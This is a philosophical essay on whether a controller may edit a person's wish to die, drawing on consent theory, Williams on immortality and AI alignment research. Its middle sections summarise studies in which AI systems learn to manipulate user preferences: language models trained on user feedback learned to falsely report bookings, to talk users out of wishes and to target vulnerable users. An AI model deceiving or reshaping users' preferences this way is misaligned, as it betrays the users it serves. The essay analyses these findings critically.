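# Editing a Person's Desires So That They No Longer Wish to Die

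## The case of a person who wishes to die and a controller who can remove the wish

Editing a person's desires so that they no longer wish to die is a problem in moral philosophy and medical ethics. It arises when one party can both change what another person wants and decide whether that person may die. If the person asks to die, the controller can grant the request, refuse it, or change the person so that they stop asking. Whether that change would be a cure or a kind of force depends on older questions about what consent is for and what makes a life go well.

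A wish to die is a settled desire for one's own life to end, not a passing impulse. The controller is whoever can both alter people's minds and decide whether they may die. An edit is a change that another party makes directly to someone's desires, moods or beliefs, without offering reasons.

### Ines

Ines has lived for four hundred years, is physically healthy, and asks to die. She has held the wish for decades, nobody is pressuring her, and she makes the request calmly each time. The controller can grant the request, refuse it, or edit her desires to remove the wish. Suppose the controller removes the wish overnight without asking her. The next morning, a friend asks Ines how she is, and she sincerely says that she wants to live.

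How troubling this looks depends a good deal on why she wanted to die, so it helps to have three versions of her.

The ill Ines wishes to die because she has a depressive disorder. She did not have the wish before she fell ill and would lose it if she recovered. The weary Ines has no illness, but she no longer has what the philosopher Bernard Williams called categorical desires, which do not depend on the assumption that one will be alive and so give a reason to go on living. The principled Ines still enjoys herself and could easily fill another century, but she judges that her life is complete and thinks it should end there.

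The weary Ines and the principled Ines have real counterparts. Dutch doctors may help a patient to die if, among other conditions, the patient's suffering is unbearable and has a mainly medical cause. Dutch politicians have argued for years about older people who want to die without being seriously ill. *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish* (Hartog, Zomers and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of a representative sample of people aged 55 and over. Of the 21,294 who answered, 267, or 1.25%, had wished for death for at least a year and were not severely ill by their own account.

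Two labels are in use for such people. "Completed life" describes those who see no future for themselves and have developed a persistent, active wish to die, without suffering caused mainly by a medical condition. "Tiredness of life" describes suffering at the prospect of living on with a very poor quality of life, again not mainly because of disease. The first label sounds like the principled Ines, but its definition fits the weary one better. *Divergent Views and Experiences Regarding ‘Completed Life’ and Euthanasia in the Netherlands* reports that a Dutch research report rejected the phrase as too rosy because it hid loneliness, poverty and the fear of total dependency.

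Real wishes to die are also more mixed than hers. Almost half of the 267 people whom Hartog and colleagues identified said they found life worthwhile at the moment, and only 36 described an active wish to end their lives. *Current wishes to die; characteristics of middle-aged and older Dutch adults* cites Dutch interview studies in which people with a wish to die also named reasons to live, such as children and grandchildren.

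Illness and judgement are also hard to separate. The psychiatrists Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen (2026), in *Understanding death wishes in later life*, describe an interview study in which only three of 31 older people with a death wish had a history of recurrent depression. They also describe a study of 1,784 older psychiatric patients, in which thinking one's life complete contributed to a death wish beyond the effect of the disorder's severity. *Taking care of oneself by regaining control* followed up people who had attempted suicide during severe depression four to five decades earlier. Treatment had mattered to them, but overcoming the suicidal feeling took more than recovering from the depression.

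So a living person may fit two versions of Ines at once. Separating the versions is still useful because it lets us vary the source of the wish while keeping the rest of the case fixed, but it has a drawback. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen stress that death wishes in later life fluctuate with health, company and a sense of meaning, and that many are reversible. With most real people, then, a controller would have good reason to wait, talk and offer help before considering anything else. The case is useful only if Ines's wish has already persisted through all of that.

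### The worry, and the example of the doctors

If the controller refuses to let Ines die, she can object that she is being kept alive against her will, and anyone can see who is responsible. If the controller removes her wish to die instead, she no longer has that objection. She says, sincerely and without fear, that she wants to live, and from then on nobody is keeping her alive against her will. Yet she is alive for the same reason as if the controller had refused, which is that the controller decided she would be. The worry is that the controller gets the outcome of a refusal without appearing to have forced anybody.

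Doctors already remove wishes to die. When someone with severe depression wants to die, doctors treat the depression, sometimes over the patient's objections. The wish lifts, and the patient is glad to be alive. Few people would tell her that her new wish to live is fake, or that the doctors should have deferred to the old one. If this is a rescue, then removing a wish to die is not wrong in itself. The absence of any complaint afterwards may simply be the result of a successful rescue.

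Psychiatrists call the expectation of later gratitude the "thank you" test, and studies have measured how often patients come to approve of the treatment they received. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, analysed interviews with 1,353 people in ten European countries, three months after their involuntary admission to hospital. They found that 62.6% thought the admission was right, while 37.4% thought it was wrong or were neutral. Approval of the admission was lower, at 57.7%, among patients whom staff had medicated by force. Other results vary widely. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later called their admission justified or the treatment beneficial, and *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* cites an English study in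 which 40% of those interviewed after a year thought their admission was justified.

These patients had various diagnoses, and the European interviewers asked them about being in hospital, not about losing a wish to die. About a third of the European sample gave no interview at three months. The results still show that gratitude after coercion is common, though a large minority of patients don't express it.

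Patients' own accounts are also mixed. One person in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients*, looking back on a forced admission, said, "I find it fantastic that one is helped like this", while others felt that treatment had restricted their autonomy. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that some patients are grateful after compulsory treatment for anorexia, but adds that medicine does not usually accept such gratitude as a justification for paternalism.

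The doctors' example fits the ill Ines best. It applies much less clearly to the principled Ines, who has no disorder to treat. Her case also highlights that the controller did not ask Ines in any of the three versions.

### Why asking matters

A person who consents to an act makes it permissible when it would otherwise wrong them. For example, taking someone's property is not theft if the owner has agreed to give it away. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) starts from this power and from the familiar fact that consent is sometimes worthless. A robber does not become the owner of a wallet when the victim hands it over, however eagerly the victim does so.

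Enoch holds that people have the power to consent because autonomy is valuable and they could not lead autonomous lives without that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. A person would have very little part in shaping their own life if others could do as they liked with that person's body and belongings, whatever the person said.

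But Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes two things that "autonomy" covers. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments.

A dinner-table example illustrates sovereignty. A daughter, worried about her parent's health, won't pass the salt. The parent understands the risk and insists. If she still refuses, she violates the parent's autonomy, even though people don't have deep commitments about salt, only because the decision belonged to the parent.

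To explain nonalienation, Enoch compares two patients who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their lives. One is a Christian Scientist, whose refusal expresses a faith central to how she sees herself. The other is terrified of needles and would be happy to lose the terror. Their refusals may be equally firm. Transfusing either patient overrides a decision, but only in the Christian Scientist's case is it also an attack on who she is. One way to describe the difference is in terms of higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Unlike the anxious patient, the Christian Scientist wants to keep the desires that lead her to refuse.

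The three versions of Ines are mostly alike in terms of sovereignty, since each made a decision about her own life and the controller replaced it. The exception is the ill Ines, if depression has damaged her competence to decide. Her decision may then carry less weight, as some patients in the recovery stories later accepted about their own decisions.

The three versions of Ines differ with respect to nonalienation. The ill Ines may resemble the patient who fears needles, in that she wants to die but wishes she didn't. If so, an edit would bring her closer to the life she cares about. But she may not have that wish, because a long depression can change a person's higher-order desires too. The principled Ines resembles the Christian Scientist. It makes no difference here whether she is right that a life can be complete, because Enoch thinks there is reason to respect the Christian Scientist's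 commitment even if Christian Science is false. The weary Ines is the hard case because she may have no deep commitment that the edit would either override or serve.

A controller might answer that Ines would have agreed to the edit if she had been well, or had seen what was coming. Such appeals to hypothetical consent sometimes succeed. A doctor may transfuse an unconscious stranger partly because the stranger would have said yes. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can meet the concern for nonalienation, because it reflects what the person is deeply committed to, but can never meet the concern for sovereignty. If a decision is Ines's to make, what she would have decided under other conditions does not settle it.

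Enoch also gives the example of a composer who insists that an apparent slip in her score is not a mistake. Other people may try to convince her that it is. They may even alter the score and say they are being loyal to her deeper musical aims, but they cannot say they are respecting her sovereignty. The controller is in the same position with Ines, who is awake and could have been part of the conversation.

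The edit is peculiar because both values seem to be restored afterwards. Ines has the last word on whether to die, and she chooses to live. Her desires agree with one another, and she is glad to have them. Enoch denies that such harmony is enough for autonomy, since preferences that someone has improved by unjust means still fall short of it. *The foundations of informed consent and bodily self-sovereignty* (2024) gives a wider account of what consent protects, which includes autonomy, non-domination (freedom from another's unchecked power), self-ownership and integrity. By that standard, Ines has a grievance even before the controller edits her, because the controller has the power to do it.

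### Persuasion, changed circumstances and treatment on request

There are other ways for Ines to stop wanting to die, and most of them raise no such problem.

Someone might instead persuade Ines to want to live. Enoch borrows from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, a distinction between two sorts of reason for having a desire. Object-given reasons concern the thing desired, while state-given reasons concern the benefits of having the desire. Beliefs show the same difference. If someone offers Ines money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money is a reason to have the belief but no evidence that it is true. A friend who tells the weary Ines about work she is needed for, or a place she would love, is offering object-given reasons, because these things might make more life worth wanting. She can weigh these reasons and reject them, whereas an edit gives her nothing to weigh. The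 controller may have an excellent state-given reason for the edit, namely that she would be happier if she wanted to live, but the controller acts on that reason without her judging it. The line between persuasion and editing is not perfectly sharp. A controller who knew exactly which words would work on her, and chose them for that rather than for their truth, would be doing something close to an edit even while talking to her.

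Ines's circumstances might change instead. An old love returns, or a new world opens for settlement, and she wants to see what happens. Here Enoch distinguishes conditions that shape a person's options from conditions that shape their preferences. When Ines picks the best of her options, it is easy to see the preference as her own, even if the options are poor.

A threat can stop a person from acting on a wish to die without removing the wish. Suppose the controller tells Ines that her descendants will lose their home if she dies, and she withdraws her request. She still wishes to die, and would ask again if the threat were lifted. The controller has coerced her, which may be as bad as an edit or worse, but she knows it and can resent it. After an edit, she would not choose to die even if her death would harm nobody.

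Treatment that Ines has asked for is the closest comparison to the controller's act, because it may work in exactly the same way, without argument. In *Acceptability of home-based transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) in bipolar depression*, people who had volunteered to have weak currents passed through the scalp thanked the researchers warmly for the chance. Such treatment differs from the controller's act because the patients made the final decision about whether it took place. If Ines is ill and says "take this wish away from me", she has exercised her sovereignty over the change, and if she never endorsed the wish, nonalienation also supports removing it.

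The fact that she would be happier if she wanted to live is a state-given reason. It is a good reason for her to ask for help, though a poor argument that her life is worth continuing. Her request may still not settle every question about the person she becomes. Enoch considers people who deliberately arrange to be less autonomous later, and suspects, while admitting that the matter is complicated, that their earlier choice does not make them fully autonomous afterwards.

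## Why a controller might change the wish instead of granting or refusing it

Someone who sincerely wants people to get what they wish for can still decide to edit a wish, because a wish and the world can be made to match by changing either one. The controller who edited Ines need not have disliked her request or wanted power over her.

### Scoring the three options

Suppose the controller scores each outcome, with numbers chosen only for illustration. Ines's survival adds 5 points, satisfying her wish about whether to live adds 10, and editing her desires subtracts 1. "Release" means letting her die, as she asks. The totals depend on which wish the controller is trying to satisfy.

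| The controller counts | Release | Refusal | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the wishes she ends with | 10 | 5 | 5 + 10 − 1 = 14 |
| the wishes she started with | 10 | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

Granting Ines's wish to die ends her life, and refusing it keeps her alive against her wishes. If the controller counts the wishes she has after the edit, changing her wish both keeps her alive and gives her what she wants, because the edited Ines wants to live.

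This result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The edit beats refusal whenever the value of satisfying a wish exceeds the deduction for editing, and it beats release whenever the value of her survival exceeds that deduction. So if the deduction is small, even a controller that places only a little value on her survival will choose the edit. A controller that places no value on it would score release at 10 and the edit at 9, and would choose release. A designer could add a further penalty for editing, but with the original numbers any penalty below 4 would leave the edit ahead.

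Counting only the wishes Ines started with removes the temptation to edit them, but it also ignores changes that happen without any editing. Suppose that before the controller has acted, an old friend comes back into Ines's life and she finds that she wants to live after all. Release still scores 10 and her continued life still scores 5, because the controller still counts the wish she has given up, so a controller who followed this rule strictly would end the life of a woman who wants to live.

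Science fiction writers have imagined controllers of the first kind that are not cruel. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm take away everything dangerous, then operate on the brains of people who are unhappy about it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), an alien species that cannot bear suffering proposes to alter humans so that they no longer feel pain, and offers to adopt some human values in return.

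### Which wishes should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. In the standard model, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change both the world and θ. The score for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is R(s, a, s′; θ). Because the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another, somebody has to decide which θ to use.

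If one course of action is best under every θ the person could reach, it doesn't matter which θ is used. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous". The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now would score the first showing at −100, but that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them breaks even at the second showing and is ahead by the third, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

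Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Similarly, the ill Ines and the principled Ines could have identical scores, and many people would still want the controller to treat only the ill one. The justification for that difference has to come from outside the model.

They compare eight standards that a system could follow.

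| Standard | What the system tries to maximise | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | each moment's score, by the wishes the person has at that moment | creating wishes that are easy to satisfy pays off |
| Final | the score of the whole history, by the wishes the person ends with | any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| Initial | the score of the whole history, by the wishes the person started with | old wishes stay in charge after the person has dropped them |
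| Natural shifts | the score by the wishes the person would have had without the system | helping someone to better wishes earns no credit, and harmful influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time | the real-time score, but only by actions that leave the person's wishes to develop as they would have anyway | often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic | the next moment's score alone | fast influence still pays, and the system cannot plan |
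| Privileged | the score by one set of wishes chosen as the correct one | somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from those wishes |
| ParetoUD | improvements that are no worse than inaction by any wishes the person could have | often only inaction qualifies |

Two of these standards resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time standard. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which comes close to the final standard, under which Ines's edit scored its 14 points.

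The initial standard ignores changes of heart, and it can also give a system reason to change someone's wishes, even though it counts only the old ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt one of Parfit's examples, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that counts only his starting wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

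Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A short-sighted system won't attempt kinds of influence that take many steps or produce results late. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where a person can have two sets of wishes and can't return to the first after moving to the second. They prove that a system following the real-time standard will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average score afterward can be higher than the best average available without the change. But clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system has reason to use it. Short-sighted and far-planning systems would both have reason to make an edit that works overnight.

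The natural-shifts and constrained standards would both rule out editing the principled Ines for the sake of her new wishes, but they would also hinder treatment of the ill Ines. If she would have stayed ill without treatment, a controller following the natural-shifts standard counts the wishes her illness would have kept producing. A controller following the constrained standard is not allowed to cure her, because a cure would change what she wants.

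ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight standards, strangely selects refusal for Ines. Refusal counts as inaction, since the controller then does nothing. By her original wishes, release scores 10, refusal 5 and the edit 4, as before. By the wishes she would have after an edit, refusal scores 15, because she would want to stay alive and does. The edit scores 14 and release 0. Release is therefore worse than inaction by the edited wishes, and the edit is worse by both sets, so only refusal remains. A controller following ParetoUD would keep Ines alive against her will indefinitely, out of regard for the wishes of a person who doesn't exist and whom only the controller could create.

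The edit also fails ParetoUD's test only because it carries a penalty. Without the penalty, it would tie with refusal under both sets of wishes, and ParetoUD would allow it. Neither set of scores includes Ines's objection to anyone changing her, which may be her only objection to the edit. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a preference about moving from one set of wishes to another, and they suggest adding one.

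They conclude that designers face a trade-off between doing almost nothing and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) openly accept the second option. They argue that ParetoUD would mostly recommend inaction, and that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable", because any tool people use affects what they come to want. They want designers to govern this influence so that people's values stay coherent, grounded in fact, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

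This is more realistic than a ban, but it doesn't obviously protect Ines. After the edit her desires are coherent, and she endorses them however long she reflects. (Whether her endorsement counts as consent is a separate question.) Her protection then depends almost entirely on what counts as "manipulation", and Kanwal and Tran would need an account of manipulation that covers the overnight edit but not the treatment of depression.

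### Systems that already shift what people want

Bob and Derek are invented examples, so they show only that the incentive can exist. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would teach a model to act on it. They trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users reacted badly to an honest report of the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

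A second model then filtered harmful conversations out of the training data. The model being trained stopped lying, but it learned to put users off the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It couldn't grant the wish and lost points for admitting this, so it learned to weaken the wish. This is very close to the controller's reasoning about Ines, although these users could at least argue with what the model told them.

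When only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy-like setting were open to manipulation, the model also learned to identify them from hints about their character and treated the others properly. Williams and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. A controller's sincere-sounding concern for Ines would therefore be weak evidence about why it chose the edit. But other language models played the users in these experiments, so we can infer little from the results about how far real people would be swayed.

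In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The rest read a fixed text that the same models had helped to produce. The people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI.

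Repeated contact may have more lasting effects. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned a partner at random. After talking for five minutes, 70.1% of those paired with an AI chose an AI for next time, against 45.5% of those paired with a human. The effect also appeared among people who had asked for a human. In a separate trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Preferences barely changed among people assigned to impersonal topics.

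Not all of this is worrying. Participants in the shorter experiments found AI more supportive than they had expected, which is an ordinary reason to want to use it again. The weary Ines might likewise regain an interest in life by finding it better than she expected.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial whose results are harder to explain as learning from a good experience. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal workings to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user. Of the 3,534 participants, 2,028 talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks, and the rest talked to one only once. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cooler ones,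 but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The trial found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

People can come to want something more while enjoying it less. A controller who counted only what people want would record this as a success. Ines's new wish to live would also raise the controller's score, whether or not her life had improved for her.

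The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* calls the general danger "preference laundering": a system's own aims gradually become the user's wishes, and the system then appears to be only serving them.

None of these experiments comes close to removing a wish that someone has held for decades. Settled preferences can also be fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their former selves, and a view about chatbots matters less than a view about one's own death. Still, a shift of a few percentage points does not show that conversation alone could change Ines's mind.

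### Changing her surroundings instead

Forbidding the controller to alter minds directly might not stop it from changing people's values. In debates on internet forums well before today's chatbots, one participant imagined an AI that aims at human well-being but cannot rewire brains, so it can influence values only in the ways humans already can. Others replied that humans already have enormous influence over each other's values. Upbringing has produced people with very different values, religions have led followers to kill and die, and the diamond company De Beers taught millions of people to want diamonds. An AI that understood how surroundings shape a mind, and controlled them from birth, could produce almost any values. Or it could leave existing people alone and create new ones who were easier to satisfy.

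The participant who had proposed the safeguard answered that no level of intelligence guarantees the ability to persuade anyone of anything. That seems right, but the controller has a much easier task, because it only has to change one wish in one person and can take a century to do it. It could track down an old love of Ines's and arrange a meeting that seems accidental, send her people who need her help, find distant posts for the friends who share her view of death, and keep postponing the hearing of her request. The return of an old love raised no problem when it simply happened, but here the controller has arranged it because it expects her wish to die to disappear as a result.

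A field experiment gives some evidence that surroundings alone can shift what people care about. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to either a chronological feed or one chosen and ranked by an algorithm for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, but their party allegiance didn't measurably change.

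Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by the accounts users chose to follow. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. If the controller's arrangements worked on Ines in this way, ending them would not bring the old wish back, because by then she would be keeping up the new friendships and projects herself. There would be no edit for anyone to find or reverse.

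A controller could even leave Ines's wish alone and change how she reports it. The 2025 paper *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments in which researchers reworded questions about people's preferences so that the answers would better fit what a learning algorithm assumed. In one experiment, the algorithm then more often learned a goal that led to near-optimal performance. The researchers wanted the algorithm to understand people better, but a controller who learns Ines's wish by asking her could also word the question to shape her answer.

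Widening the ban to cover surroundings could make it so broad that the controller couldn't do anything, because everything a person sees or hears changes their brain a little, as one of the forum participants pointed out. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence is about that broad. It covers any departure from the way the person's wishes would have developed if the system had done nothing, so passing on a letter from an old friend could qualify.

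A more useful test might be whether the arrangement would still work if Ines knew about it. A friend who sets up the same reunion can explain the hope behind it beforehand, and Ines can still go and enjoy it. If the controller's plan depends on her believing that the meeting and the delays were accidental, she has no more chance to judge it than she had to judge the overnight edit.

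## What a wish to die rests on and what an edit could change

A wish to die usually depends on other mental states, such as pain, low mood, a belief about the future or having nothing left to look forward to. A controller could change one of these and let the wish fade, or remove the wish and leave the rest. Comparing these options is easier if we know what keeps people wanting to live. The best-known account of this is in Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973).

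### What carries a person forward

Many desires depend on the assumption that one will be alive, and Williams calls these desires conditional. *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (Gorman, 2016) gives the example of wanting to keep wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. That desire is no reason to try to reach ninety. Wanting to eat when hungry is no reason to stay alive either, because the dead aren't hungry.

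Someone who expects something terrible in their future might seriously consider whether to go on living and decide to do so. Conditional desires cannot have settled the question, because they apply only if the person is going to be alive, which is what the person was deciding. Some other desire must have led them to go on, such as a desire to care for a child or to see the world. Williams calls this a categorical desire. In a later essay, he adds that most people have a network of projects, so losing one doesn't usually leave a person with no reason to live.

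Williams thinks a bare desire to stay alive probably couldn't give someone a reason to go on living. He grants that people have an instinct for self-preservation and that humanity needs it. But someone already weighing whether to live gets little help from "I want to stay alive", since that desire is part of what they are weighing. It needs support from a desire for something else, even if this is only the hope that they will come to want new things and get them.

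If a controller gave Ines a desire to live and nothing else, that desire would therefore be fragile. She might feel it strongly every morning, but if she ever seriously asked why she should go on, she would find nothing that supported it.

Williams's essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Elina Makropulos's father, a court physician, gave her an elixir that has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. At 342 she is bored, cold and indifferent, and singing and silence have become the same to her. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies. Williams says that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened, and he thinks any human being who lived long enough would reach the same state. A person whose character stays the same will eventually use up the desires that go with it. If the character changes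 enough to supply new desires, the person deciding today may have no reason to look forward to the later life, because Williams thinks survival is worth wanting only if it bears on what they care about now.

The weary Ines resembles Makropulos, but weariness can have another source. Williams imagines that Makropulos's experiences keep changing instead of repeating, and concludes that she could keep her character only by withdrawing from them. Someone might also tire of life because the language, the music and the neighbourhoods she loved have gone. She still has categorical desires but can no longer satisfy them, so an edit designed to cure boredom wouldn't address her weariness.

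### Taking the boredom away

Williams argues that removing an immortal's boredom would not solve the underlying problem. He agrees that if boredom were only an unpleasant side effect of a long life, we could imagine the life without it. But he describes boredom as a reaction "almost perceptual in character to the poverty of one's relation to the environment". Thinking the boredom away would not improve the immortal's circumstances, just as losing the sense of smell stops a person noticing damp walls but doesn't dry them. Williams calls it an "impoverishment" of the immortal's consciousness of those circumstances. He adds that either being bored or not being bored may be a sign that a person isn't noticing enough. For example, one could keep the immortal content at every moment by removing any awareness of other times, interests and possibilities.

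Tanyi and Karlander (2013) argue in *Immortal Curiosity* that if boredom is a reaction to an impoverished life, it is evidence of the poverty and not its cause. They use this point against Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, who argue that an immortal could tire of particular repeated experiences without tiring of life as such. Tanyi and Karlander reply that neither the presence nor the absence of either kind of boredom settles whether the life is worth wanting. A controller who removes Ines's boredom has not shown that her life is any better, and has removed some of the evidence that it was poor.

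Research on boredom gives Williams some support. Danckert (2023), in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, describes boredom as a signal that a person's engagement with their surroundings or their own thoughts has left an optimal zone. The signal helps restore engagement and so helps end the boredom. On this account, boredom reflects only how engaged a person is now, so someone may be bored in a world full of things they would love.

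A critic could reply that human brains just happen to get bored with repeated things, that other minds might not, and that a mind that stayed interested needn't be missing anything. *Utopic Nightmares*, an online essay, defends direct control over emotions by comparing it to how people already avoid company that makes them feel terrible. If such control made life too predictable to be exciting, the essay suggests, people could edit that response as well. *Against Against Boredom* answers that eliminating boredom would be morally objectionable. *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

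The comparison with bad company doesn't work, because leaving bad company changes a person's circumstances, and Williams doesn't object to that kind of remedy. The point about contingency is harder to answer. Colour vision is contingent too, and people still learn about the world from it, so contingency alone doesn't discredit boredom. But boredom is a reaction to the relation between Ines and her surroundings, and a controller can change that relation by changing Ines. Suppose the controller sharpens her hearing and musical memory, so that she notices structure in a string quartet that she could never hear before. If she then stops being bored with music, it is because there is more in it for her than there was, and not because she is failing to notice something. Williams has a good argument against dulling boredom, but it doesn't obviously apply to this kind of change.

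### Whether anything is left to interest her

Most of Williams's critics have attacked his claim that everyone would eventually run out of things to live for. Gorman defends a version of it by distinguishing the boredom Williams needs from more ordinary kinds. A person can be bored with one thing, such as a television series after four episodes in a row, or with everything. The boredom may pass, or it may be insurmountable, meaning that the person correctly feels that nothing could hold their interest again. Williams needs insurmountable boredom with everything. A person can lack categorical desires without being bored in this way. Gorman imagines an Eternally Sleeping Beauty who has no memory of waking before and hasn't yet developed any such desires, but who surely isn't bored.

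On Gorman's account, being interested in something means using one's capacities on the aspects of it that one can care about, and a person can exhaust these aspects. A favourite film is no worse at the hundredth viewing, but the viewer may have run out of ways to engage with it. Even if the world contains infinitely many possible pursuits, Ines could run out if her character and past leave only a finite number that she could take a real interest in. She also can't solve the problem by deciding to be interested in something. A passenger flying to London takes an interest in finding the right seat only in order to get to London. If Ines adopted an interest purely to have a reason to live, it would likewise have no force of its own, and Gorman thinks it would alienate her from what she was doing.

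In *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, Bruckner (2012) argues that ordinary human traits would keep boredom away. People forget, so they can enjoy things again that they experienced long ago. Their desires often return some time after being satisfied, and they are ingenious enough to keep inventing new pursuits and ways of life.

Gorman is only partly convinced. After a thousand years away from the piano, someone might take it up again with enthusiasm. But memory is selective and may retain exactly what made a pursuit interesting, and a person who suspects that she has done it before and tired of it might find it futile to start again. New inventions would also have to differ in interesting ways. A trumpet with a slightly longer bell would offer little to someone who had mastered the trumpet. Gorman puts more hope in desires that renew themselves, such as wanting to paint one's best picture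 yet or to do one good deed a day.

Tanyi and Karlander look to curiosity and distinguish two kinds. Acquisitive curiosity drives a person to collect knowledge, while observational curiosity is the desire to see what will happen. Nobody can picture complete knowledge, so the prospect of reaching it can't make anyone lose interest. They think observational curiosity would suit an immortal better, because centuries of collecting knowledge might either keep changing a person's character or crowd everything else out of it.

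They also point out how Williams might answer their objection. A desire could lose its power to motivate without being satisfied. For example, Ines may have stopped wondering how the next century will turn out, even though she still doesn't know.

Gorman concludes that some people could enjoy an endless life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Gorman's later chapter *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death* repeats that people are poorly placed to know whether they have the necessary traits. The only sure way to find out is to live for a very long time. Because Ines has begun to do this, her report that nothing interests her any more deserves more weight than a forty-year-old's, but it isn't conclusive. Gorman notes that people who keep engaging with the same things in the same way can develop a sort of tunnel vision, in which everything looks dull although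 some of it isn't.

Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, accepts that we may never run out of things to live for, but denies that this defeats Williams. In his view, Williams needs to claim only that running out is conceivable, and that anyone who does will have died too late. Pointing to other people's inexhaustible hobbies then doesn't answer someone who is already in that state. If the weary Ines is in it, the replies to Williams give the controller a reason to search hard for something that might still interest her, but no assurance that such a thing exists.

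### Feeling bored and having a boring life

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which advanced AI has made human effort unnecessary and human nature has become "fully malleable". People there could abolish the feeling of boredom, but he argues that they couldn't abolish boringness in the same way, because whether a life is boring depends on more than how the person feels about it. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired himself to take great joy in carving perfect table legs. Peer isn't bored, but it would be odd to conclude that his life is interesting.

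This is close to Williams's point about perception, but Bostrom is more hopeful about what people could build in such a world. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), he starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. He then adds "experience texture", so that the pleasure is a response to something, such as beauty or an understood truth. Finally, he adds artificial purpose, which people can create by setting themselves goals that they must reach by limited means, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole.

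It is less clear whether this would be enough. Hammerton (2024) complains in a review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, that the book doesn't settle how far rich experience can make up for a loss of meaning. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good could give a life meaning even if the person no longer produces anything of value, but Hammerton finds no systematic defence of this against rival views.

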